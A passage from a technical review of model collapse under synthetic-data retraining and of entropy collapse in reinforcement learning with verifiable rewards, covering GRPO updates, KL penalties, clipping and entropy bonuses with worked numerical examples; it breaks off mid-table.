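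The permanent error scales with the square of the synthetic share, so it shrinks quickly as the share falls. Suppose the noise variance and the mismatch both equal 1. A synthetic share of 10% leaves a permanent error of 0.01, which becomes the largest part of the error at around 100 examples per input dimension. A share of 1% leaves a permanent error of 0.0001, which becomes the largest part at about 10,000 examples per dimension. A 1% share is therefore enough to stop improvement eventually, but only once the error is very small. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models can make the problem worse, though the trend may reverse beyond the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly.

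Some of Kazdan et al.'s own results also suggest this. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of real and generated answers to instructions. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a modest number of generated ones (about 1,024 was best) lowered the error on real data. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding generated ones almost always raised it. Purely real datasets even beat mixed ones with ten times as many real examples. Both the number of real examples and their share of the mixture had a statistically significant effect, but the number explained more of the variation.

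This result shouldn't be generalized to all generated text, because the answers came from a model fine-tuned on the same data, and Kazdan's team removed only the overlong ones, without checking quality. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) shows a more favourable case in pretraining, where a model rewrites existing human-written documents. The best share of rewritten text rose with the computing budget. At $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, a model trained with 32% rewrites beat one with none on most benchmarks. Benchmarks mostly test common skills, so these results don't show whether rare content survived.

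### One curve, two verdicts

Much of the disagreement is about how each group defines collapse. In the accumulation row of the table above, the error after 100 models is 1.63 times that of the first model and has almost stopped rising. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so by their definition the loop has not collapsed. But the dataset is now 100 times larger, and if all of it were real, the error would have dropped to about a hundredth of its starting value. Dohmatob's team uses collapse to mean that extra data has stopped helping, and by that definition the same loop has collapsed almost completely.

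The groups also make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Dohmatob's mismatch is fixed, as if all the text came from a single flawed model that never improves. In a retraining loop that receives fresh real data, the model that generates the next batch gets better, so the mismatch can shrink each round.

Schaeffer and colleagues respond to this confusion by making separate forecasts for separate definitions. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error, because developers add new data without deleting the old. They do expect some loss of rare data and of whole clusters of similar data, but don't know how much or how fast. They leave open whether generated data will change the rate at which models improve with more data. Three of the four researchers also worked on one or both of the accumulation papers, so their paper is a defence of their own research programme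 as well as a review. Still, their forecast about rare data is close to what their critics worry about, and the example of the faces without glasses supports it.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that diversity loss may affect low-resource languages and marginalized communities earlier and more severely than others, because the data often covers them thinly.

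### How little fresh real data is enough

So far the only real data has been the original batch. But people keep writing on the web, and developers collect this new text mixed with generated text, often without being able to tell the two apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, solved this case exactly for Gaussian data. In their setup, all data accumulates, a share $\alpha_t$ of each new batch is generated, and training treats every example alike.

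The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

where $n_t$ is the size of the new batch and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool after adding it. Each term is the share of the whole pool that consists of newly arrived real data. The condition has an intuitive origin. The generated part of a batch reproduces the model's current error on average, while the real part pulls the estimate toward the truth. Each round therefore multiplies the inherited error by one minus the fresh real share, and the product of these factors reaches zero only if the shares add up to infinity.

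Any constant real share satisfies this, even 1%. With batches of equal size, the share can also shrink toward zero, provided it does so slowly enough:

- A real share of $1/\ln(t+2)$ is safe. It is 14% in round 1,000 and still 7% in round one million.
- A share of $1/\sqrt{t}$ is too little. It is 3% in round 1,000 and 0.1% in round one million.

Under the $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule, the total number of real examples still grows without limit, reaching about 2,000 batches' worth after a million rounds. A model trained on only the real examples would keep improving, but the pooled model doesn't because generated data arrives so much faster.

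However, convergence can be very slow. If generated data makes up less than half of each batch, the squared error of the estimated mean falls at the normal rate, and halving it takes roughly twice the data. Above one half, halving the error takes four times the data at a generated share of 75%, 32 times at 90%, and about $10^{15}$ times at 99%, where the guarantee of convergence has no practical value. At 100% the error never shrinks, although it also never exceeds twice its initial value.

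Turgeman and Tirer tested their predictions on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the first model on 5,000 real images, then added 5,000 images in a fixed mixture in each of eight further rounds. They scored the results with FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The first model scored 33.8.

| Generated share of each new batch | Final FID | FID with only the real images |
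|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

The order matches the theory, as does the much larger benefit of detecting and removing generated images when they are the majority. But at 75%, the score stopped improving partway through, whereas under the Gaussian model it should have kept improving. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that better training or a larger network might fix that. Each mixture had only one training run.

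These guarantees also assume that the old data stays in the pool. Zhang and colleagues studied a loop that adds fresh real data in every round but discards the older data. In that loop, the risk of losing the core of a rare mode after six rounds depends on the share of real data, how rare the mode is and how noisy the generated examples are.

### What share of new text do models write?

These thresholds are less useful because nobody knows the value of $\alpha$ for the web. Kazdan and colleagues and Schaeffer's team both cite an old, indirect figure from February 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's output at about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer's team describes this as a thousandth of all the words that humanity produces daily.

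That figure is a rate of writing, and it includes replies to private questions that never reach a public page. It also omits text from every other company's models. Even an accurate count of AI-written web pages would not give the generated share of a training set, because developers remove duplicates, score pages for quality and give some sources more weight than others. Large numbers of low-quality generated pages might barely enter the data, while polished ones might pass the filters easily. Applying the thresholds would require measuring the mixture after filtering.

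### Selection as a narrowing force

Filtering is also the main difference between actual practice and the experiments above. Kazdan and colleagues call their tests pessimistic because they ignore data quality. A developer can have people choose the better of two outputs, or use a reward model, which is a network trained to predict such choices. For code and mathematics, a verifier can reject wrong answers. All of these methods can keep a model's errors out of the next training set, which is an advantage over retraining on unfiltered outputs.

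But choosing the best outputs also removes variety, and more reliably than chance does. Unlike neutral drift, selection lowers the expected share of every output that scores below average, including good ones.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when a model repeatedly retrains on the outputs that people prefer. The expected reward, or average score under those preferences, rises to the maximum available. The variance of the reward falls to zero because the model ends up producing only top-scoring outputs. Mixing in real data at each round prevents this.

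Even a slight preference for one answer can reduce diversity. For example, a model gives three acceptable answers, A, B and C, each a third of the time. People find A and B equally good but choose C over either one 55% of the time. In each round, the model produces many pairs of answers, a person keeps one from each pair, and the next model trains on the answers kept.

Let $c$ be C's share. Both answers in a pair are C with probability $c^2$, and C is then certain to be kept. Exactly one is C with probability $2c(1-c)$, and C then wins 55% of the time. The new share is therefore

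$$c' = c^2 + 0.55 \times 2c(1-c) = c + 0.1\,c(1-c)$$

If an answer scores 1 when it is C and 0 otherwise, then the average score is $c$ and its variance is $c(1-c)$.

| Round | Share of C | Share of A and of B, each | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 57% | 21% | 0.24 |
| 20 | 79% | 11% | 0.17 |
| 30 | 91% | 4% | 0.08 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.01 |

This loss happens even though none of the answers is bad and the samples are large enough to rule out chance as the cause. If the 55% reflects a difference between people, then 45% of them prefer A to C, but after 50 rounds they almost never get A. A stricter judge makes the loss much faster. If C won every comparison, it would make up 99.8% of answers after four rounds.

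If a tenth of each training set is real data, in which the three answers are still equally common, C's share settles at 56%, with 22% each for A and B. With only 1% real data, C settles at 93.5%. Without selection, either amount would eventually restore all three answers to a third each. With selection, a constant supply of real data prevents total collapse but leaves the shares permanently distorted. The size of the distortion depends on the strength of the preference relative to the supply of real data.

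Image models show the same drift toward preferred outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) retrained a generator on CIFAR-10 images under a preference for airplanes, and airplanes made up a growing share of its output. Adding real images moved the mixture back toward the original. When an adversary tampered with the preference choices, a limited amount of real data was no longer enough to protect the model.

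How much variety a filter removes depends on how finely it grades answers. A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives every correct answer the same score. If A, B and C are all correct, their relative shares stay the same on average, so one can disappear only by chance. (Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection to a model's own attempts within a single training run, with additional complications.) A reward model that gives each answer a slightly different score will favour one of them even when the difference doesn't reflect quality.

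Researchers can also select for variety directly. Shi and colleagues built each training set by choosing a high-entropy subset, one whose images lie far from their nearest neighbours, from a pool of real and generated images. This slowed the shift from making new images to copying old ones, and the resulting models scored better on FID than the baselines. The method needs some access to real or older data, because selection cannot bring back an image that has already left the pool.

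## Why does reinforcement learning lower a model's entropy?

In RLVR, where a model trains on its own verified attempts, entropy often falls close to zero, and most of the fall comes early. Part of the fall happens because the model improves, which means wrong answers lose probability. The rest depends on how the training algorithm shifts probability among correct answers, even though a verifier that only accepts or rejects scores them all the same.

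### One GRPO update

GRPO is short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of $K$ rollouts, often eight, and the verifier gives each one a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

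If four of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and the seven wrong ones have −0.38 each. If seven are correct, they have 0.38 each and the wrong one has −2.65. When all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop such prompts from training.

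Every token in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage, whether or not that token helped. The update then changes the network's weights so as to raise the log-probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower it for tokens with a negative one. (GRPO usually takes several such steps per batch and clips those that would change a probability too far. Loosening that limit is one of the remedies for entropy collapse.)

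Suppose each logit is a separate parameter. If the model samples token $a$ with advantage $A$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ raises that token's logit by $\eta A(1-p_a)$ and lowers the logit of every other token $b$ by $\eta A p_b$. For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model samples the rarest one with an advantage of 1 and $\eta = 0.5$. The rarest token's logit rises by 0.45 and the other two fall by 0.35 and 0.10, so the rarest token's probability rises from 10% to 19%.

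That is the effect of one sample. Averaged over everything the model might have sampled, the change in a token's logit is

$$\delta_a = \eta\, p_a A_a$$

where $A_a$ is now the average advantage of rollouts that continue with token $a$. The factor $p_a$ appears because an update can only reward tokens that the model sampled, and it samples common tokens more often.

### From logits to entropy

Cui and colleagues connect these logit changes to entropy with a short derivation, adapted from an article by Jiacai Liu. Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\delta_i$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

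$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta), \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_j p_j \delta_j$$

Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and its first-order change is

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i \Delta p_i \log p_i - \sum_i \Delta p_i$$

The second sum is zero, because probabilities always add up to one. Putting the first equation into what remains gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)\log p_i = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{i\sim p}\big(\log p_i,\ \delta_i\big)$$

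When tokens that were already likely get the larger logit increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises when unlikely tokens get the larger increases.

The three tokens above have an entropy of 0.80 nats. Adding 0.5 to the logit of the most common token changes the probabilities to 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, and entropy falls to 0.64. Adding 0.5 to the logit of the rarest token instead gives 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15, and entropy rises to 0.88. The covariance formula predicts changes of −0.156 and +0.075, close to the exact changes of −0.161 and +0.077, so the approximation works well even for a fairly large step.

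When only one token's logit changes, the formula simplifies to $\Delta H \approx -\delta\, p\,(\log p + H)$. Raising the logit lowers entropy only if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 in this example. This threshold rises as the model becomes more certain, and at an entropy of 0.05 nats it is 0.95.

### Why the common tokens dominate

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts token updates into four kinds. Entropy falls when training rewards a common token or penalizes a rare one, and rises when it rewards a rare token or penalizes a common one. All four kinds occur during training, so entropy falls steadily only if the updates that lower it outweigh those that raise it.

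One source of imbalance is that pretrained models are often right about what they find likely. Treat the three tokens as complete answers, exactly one of which is correct, and suppose the model is calibrated, so that each answer is the correct one as often as its probability suggests. The expected GRPO update then changes entropy as follows, per unit of learning rate:

| Probability of the correct answer | How often this happens | Change in entropy |
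|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | −0.215 |
| 0.2 | 20% | +0.166 |
| 0.1 | 10% | +0.107 |

The average is −0.107. This calibrated model loses entropy because its most probable answer is usually right and because the update has a larger effect when that answer is right. A model whose most probable answers were mostly wrong would gain entropy at first.

Measurements fit this account. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and tracked the covariance over whole responses. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy was falling fast, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive. It was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, where the model's preferred answers are less reliable. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained on only correct rollouts and stayed high when they trained on only incorrect ones.

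Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, added up the estimated entropy changes of all tokens at each step of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, when entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25, and approached zero as entropy levelled off near zero. The entropy curves were very similar whether they ran GRPO with its usual eight updates per batch of rollouts or with only one, so the collapse doesn't come from training on rollouts that a slightly older version of the policy generated.

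The covariance formula may be inaccurate for a real network because its derivation gives every logit its own parameter. In a language model, all the logits depend on shared weights, and an update for one prompt changes the probabilities for others. Hao and colleagues compared Cui's estimate with the entropy changes they measured during ordinary GRPO training and found a correlation between zero and 0.05 in three models. Their own estimate, which uses the entropy at each position and accounts for clipping, reached about 0.4.

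This is a harder test than the one Cui's team ran, which compared two curves over a whole training run. The result makes the covariance a poor tool for identifying which updates lower entropy, but it doesn't refute the mechanism, since Hao's formula contains the same factor $(\log p + H)$.

### Eleven models and one curve

To measure how general the collapse is, Cui's team also trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Training started directly from the base models, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting point.

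In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling toward zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so both changed very little in the last two thirds of training.

Accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ also followed a simple curve:

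$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between models and training sets, but these two numbers were enough to fit more than 200 measurements from a run. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't change the curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the coefficients varied smoothly with model size, which suggests that researchers could estimate a large model's coefficients from small models.

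If the law holds, accuracy has a ceiling of $R = b - a$, the formula's value at $H = 0$, because entropy can't go below zero. With invented coefficients of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, a model would score 27% at an entropy of 0.5 and 38% at 0.1, and it could never exceed 40%. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The formula takes entropy as an input, so it doesn't predict how long a model will take to reach a given accuracy.

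At small entropies $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$ (at 0.25 the two differ by 0.03), so under the exponential law accuracy rises by a nearly constant amount for each unit of entropy lost. Some of this loss is unavoidable. On a question with one short right answer, a model that goes from 70% to 100% accuracy has to lose entropy, and it has none left to lose once it always answers correctly. The fit can't distinguish this harmless loss from that of a model that stops improving because it no longer tries anything new. Entropy and accuracy could also level off because the model has learned what it can from the training problems.

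Cui and colleagues note that work with other starting models, or with training data from outside the policy, found different entropy patterns, and they don't consider the law universal. They also don't see the ceiling as an inherent limit of reinforcement learning, since it applies only if entropy is allowed to run out. Later experiments test this more directly by keeping entropy up.

### What an accuracy reward leaves open

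None of this settles whether a model *should* end up with a single solution, according to the objective it trains on. For one prompt, that objective is the total probability of the correct responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y\,\in\,\mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of responses that the verifier accepts. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that any policy with all its probability on correct responses scores 1, the maximum. With two correct solutions, a 50/50 split, a 99/1 split and a 100/0 split are all equally good.

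In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that, without an entropy term, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response (Proposition 4.1). The 50/50 split is a counterexample, since it also scores 1, the maximum.

Ma and colleagues misapply a theorem about linear programming. The possible policies form a simplex, which for three responses is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give the same response. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner, but it can also reach it along a whole edge, as it does here whenever two responses are correct. Their appendix shows that any distribution over correct responses achieves the best value, then restricts the conclusion to optima at a corner. The proposition omits that restriction, so it is true only if a prompt has exactly one correct response.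 Ma and colleagues also measured rising overconfidence during training, and that finding doesn't depend on the proposition, but it needs a different explanation.

The objective does put an upper limit on entropy. Suppose the 0.7 and 0.1 answers from the earlier example are both correct and the 0.2 answer is wrong. A perfect policy gives the wrong answer no probability, so its entropy can be anywhere from zero to $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Perfect accuracy therefore requires entropy to fall by only 0.11 nats from its starting value of 0.80, and any further drop comes from the path that training takes.

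### Why the likelier solution gains anyway

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive that path for a softmax policy that chooses among whole outcomes. Since each logit changes at the rate $p_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the outcome's advantage, the ratio of two outcomes changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

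Two correct answers have the same advantage $a$, so the right-hand side becomes $a(p_i - p_j)$, which is positive whenever $i$ is the more likely answer. The model samples that answer more often, so its logit increases more and it becomes even more likely.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the objective causes collapse whatever the optimization algorithm. But the factor $p_i$ comes from ordinary gradient ascent on the logits. Cui and colleagues also give the formula for the *natural* policy gradient, which measures step size by how much the probabilities change. With this method, the logit change is $\eta A_i$, without the factor $p_i$. Two equally good answers then get equal logit increases, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, even though the objective is the same.

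The difference can be calculated. Start with the 0.7 and 0.1 answers correct and the 0.2 answer wrong, and follow each rule until accuracy reaches 99%:

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Ordinary gradient | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Natural gradient | 87% | 12% | 1% | 0.43 |

Both policies are equally accurate, but the ordinary gradient has cut the rare solution's probability by more than two thirds, while the natural gradient has raised it slightly. GRPO follows the ordinary-gradient path in this simplified setting, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of learning but not its direction. Natural gradients require too much computation for routine use in language models, so the comparison is mainly useful for showing that the training dynamics cause the loss.

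The calculation also shows that the collapse is slower than Sinha and colleagues suggest. They describe the ratio as growing exponentially, but the advantage in their equation shrinks as wrong answers disappear. In the example, the ratio of the two correct answers grew from 7 to about 31 while the error rate fell by a factor of 20. If the model never made mistakes, the expected update would be zero and the ratio would stop changing.

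Real training adds sampling noise. Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO with a small set of possible outputs, three of them correct, so they could observe every probability exactly. When the correct outputs started with unequal probabilities, the most likely one took over. One also took over when they started equal, because it got a few extra samples by chance and the update amplified its lead. This resembles the neutral drift in the word-counting loop, except that here the leader's expected share also grows.

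A correct solution also becomes hard to recover once its probability is much lower than one in $K$. With $K = 8$ rollouts per prompt, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in 0.8%. A softmax policy never reduces the probability to zero, so Lochab and colleagues overstate the loss when they call it irreversible. But sampling the rare solution doesn't help much if the other seven rollouts are also correct, because its advantage is then zero. On a hard prompt, where the other seven are wrong, the rare solution gets an advantage of 2.65, and reinforcement learning makes it more common.

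Sinha and colleagues saw a similar takeover in a task where a policy moves across a grid with four equally rewarding regions. The policy trained with GRPO ended up mostly in one region, even with an entropy bonus. Language models are more complicated than either simulation because two solutions to a problem share most of their tokens and all of the network's weights, so rewarding one can also make the other more likely. The equations therefore predict the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

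### What a KL penalty changes

Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. This removes the tie between correct answers, because the objective now has exactly one optimum:

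$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Two papers draw opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) observes that the optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model could write, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings nearly all of that probability belongs to one kind of solution. Their argument rests on the ratio between any two responses at the optimum:

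$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

If two answers' rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty lets that difference greatly change the ratio of their probabilities. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that was seven times rarer than the other in the reference model would become about 3,100 times more common. The optimum still gives the other answer a nonzero probability, but nobody would see it in practice. Reward models that grade responses on a fine scale are prone to this problem.

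With a verifier, all correct answers have the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between any two of them, however weak or strong the penalty. If the reference model wrote one solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a one-mode target, which is fair if the goal is to cover all the solutions. But the target is no narrower among correct answers than the reference model was. In the running example, it keeps the ratio at 7 to 1, as the natural gradient does, so it can't explain why a model loses a correct solution it used to find.

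The formula also does not apply to runs without a penalty, which include Cui's main experiments. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* states this restriction and adds that training on a model's own samples still favours solutions close to the starting point.

When the penalty is weak, training may end far from the optimum. The penalized objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. In the running example, $\pi^*$ gives close to 87.5% probability to the common solution and 12.5% to the rare one. A policy that drops the rare solution completely has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.875) = 0.13$ nats from $\pi^*$. With $\beta = 0.001$, this lowers the objective by only 0.00013, as much as getting one more question wrong in about 7,500.

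## Can entropy be kept up during training, and does that help?

Several methods reliably slow or stop the fall in entropy during training. Some add a term to the objective that rewards entropy. Others leave the objective as it is and limit how much an update can change the probabilities of particular tokens. It is less clear that this helps, because models with very different entropies often score about the same.

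### An entropy bonus

The simplest remedy adds $\alpha H$ to the quantity that training maximizes, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\alpha$ is a coefficient that the developer chooses. If each logit is a separate parameter, the bonus changes the logit of token $i$ by

$$\delta_i = -\eta\,\alpha\,p_i(\log p_i + H)$$

which follows from the entropy gradient that Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derive. For tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the changes are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15, each multiplied by $\eta\alpha$, so the common token loses ground to both of the others. If one token already has 99.9% of the probability and another has 0.1%, the second gains only 0.007. The bonus is therefore weakest where the model has already become certain.

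An entropy bonus also raises the probability of nonsense tokens along with promising alternatives, which makes its coefficient $\alpha$ hard to set. Suppose exactly one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The policy that maximizes reward plus bonus makes the correct token $e^{1/\alpha}$ times as likely as any other. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it writes the correct token 99.98% of the time, and the bonus has almost no effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it writes the correct token only 18% of the time and a wrong one the other 82%.

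Real runs use much smaller coefficients, such as 0.001, but they are still sensitive to the value chosen. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a suitable value is hard to choose in advance because the effect depends heavily on both the coefficient and the training data. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had the same problem with a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent's first version stopped improving, and its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070. The next two versions added a fixed bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was small, and the output became noise when it was large.

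In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues trained with fixed coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002, and both runs kept more entropy than plain GRPO. Verma's conclusion that no constant coefficient can work, because the pressure on entropy changes during training, is therefore too strong as a general rule.

Skywork's developers let the coefficient adjust itself. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the developer sets a target entropy $\delta$, and the bonus applies only while entropy is below it:

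$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $c_k$ grows by a fixed amount after each step where entropy is below the target and shrinks by the same amount after each step where entropy is at or above it. This corrects a starting coefficient that is too small, but someone still has to choose the target.

### The limit on a rare token

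GRPO usually takes several steps on each batch of rollouts. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them, so the algorithm tracks the ratio $r$ between each token's current probability and its old one. The objective for a token with advantage $A$ is

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by more than the upper bound allows, the token's gradient is zero for the rest of that batch. The lower bound does the same for tokens that are losing probability. Both $\varepsilon$ values are normally 0.2.

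*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows why clipping hurts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% before the clip stops it. For a token at 90%, the bound is 108%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. DAPO therefore raises $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 and leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2, a change known as Clip-Higher.

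The rare token can now reach 1.28% instead of 1.2%. This small difference compounds over batches. If every batch pushed the token exactly to the bound, it would go from 1% to 50% in 16 batches, compared with 22 under the old limit.

Hao and colleagues explain the effect on entropy with their four kinds of update. The upper clip mostly blocks updates that would make rare tokens in correct responses more likely, and those updates raise entropy. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ lowers entropy, because it lets training make rare tokens in wrong responses even less likely.

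Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, assigned rewards at random to separate the effect of clipping from that of learning. With both clipping bounds at 0.2, entropy fell in models from three families. They also proved that the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it, assuming that one token has nearly all the probability. In the model they checked, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training.

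With real rewards, entropy fell even when Park and colleagues removed the upper clip, so clipping adds to the decline but isn't the only cause. Jin and colleagues found the same when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a starting entropy of about 0.37. With a single update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping never takes effect, but entropy still fell to 0.12. With four updates, it fell to 0.018. Adding Clip-Higher to the four-update run raised the final entropy to 0.54, well above the start. With Clip-Higher, more updates per batch made entropy rise faster. Reusing a batch therefore seems to amplify the change in entropy, whether it is rising or falling.

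A uniformly higher bound also gives some fairly common tokens more room. For example, a token at 60% probability can rise to 77% instead of 72%. Chen, Shi and their coauthors therefore make the bound depend on the token's current probability, wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones, and change it during training.

The effect on accuracy is modest. Adding Clip-Higher in DAPO raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, from 36% to 38%. All of DAPO's changes together raised it from 30% to 50%. Park and colleagues removed the upper clip completely in three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of a single attempt barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%, but pass@32 rose from 53.5% to 58.5% because the added entropy made the attempts more varied.

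### Holding back selected tokens

Cui and colleagues based Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on their covariance account of entropy loss. For each token in a batch, both methods take the log-probability minus the batch average and multiply it by the advantage minus its batch average. The product is large when training strongly rewards a token that was already likely or penalizes an unlikely one.

According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Clip-Cov picks a small random share of the tokens with high products and drops their gradients. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest products and adds a KL penalty only to those tokens. Verma set the share for Clip-Cov to two tokens in every ten thousand.

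The selection may matter less than this derivation suggests. Hao and colleagues found that the covariance estimate hardly tracked measured entropy changes. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found that a covariance formula predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 comparisons between successive checkpoints. They used the actual logit changes over the whole vocabulary, whereas Clip-Cov uses the advantage as a rough stand-in for those changes.

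Jin and colleagues also tried dropping the gradients of a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. This method averaged 44.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for Clip-Cov.

Positive-advantage reweighting multiplies the loss of every token with a positive advantage by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Rewarding likely tokens is the main cause of falling entropy, and a smaller $\lambda$ weakens those rewards. In one version, $\lambda$ starts at 0, rises by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2 and falls by 0.05 when it is below. When positive advantages were left out for the whole run, entropy ended at 0.88 and average mathematics accuracy was 42.7%, lower than with plain GRPO.

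Several methods give larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions, which are meant to encourage exploration. They can instead speed up a decline in entropy that is already under way, because, as Hao and colleagues show, entropy changes most at those positions, in either direction.

### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues' fitted curve suggests that a model loses entropy as it gains accuracy, and that accuracy stops rising when no entropy is left. Jin and colleagues tested this by keeping entropy near its starting value. They measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to 1,000 training prompts, set the adaptive bonus's target to that value, 0.366, and trained as usual. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without a bonus, which had levelled off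 early.

The table compares this run with others that used the same model and data. Accuracy is the average over 64 attempts per problem.

| Method | Entropy | AIME 2024 | Five mathematics benchmarks | Coding and instruction following |
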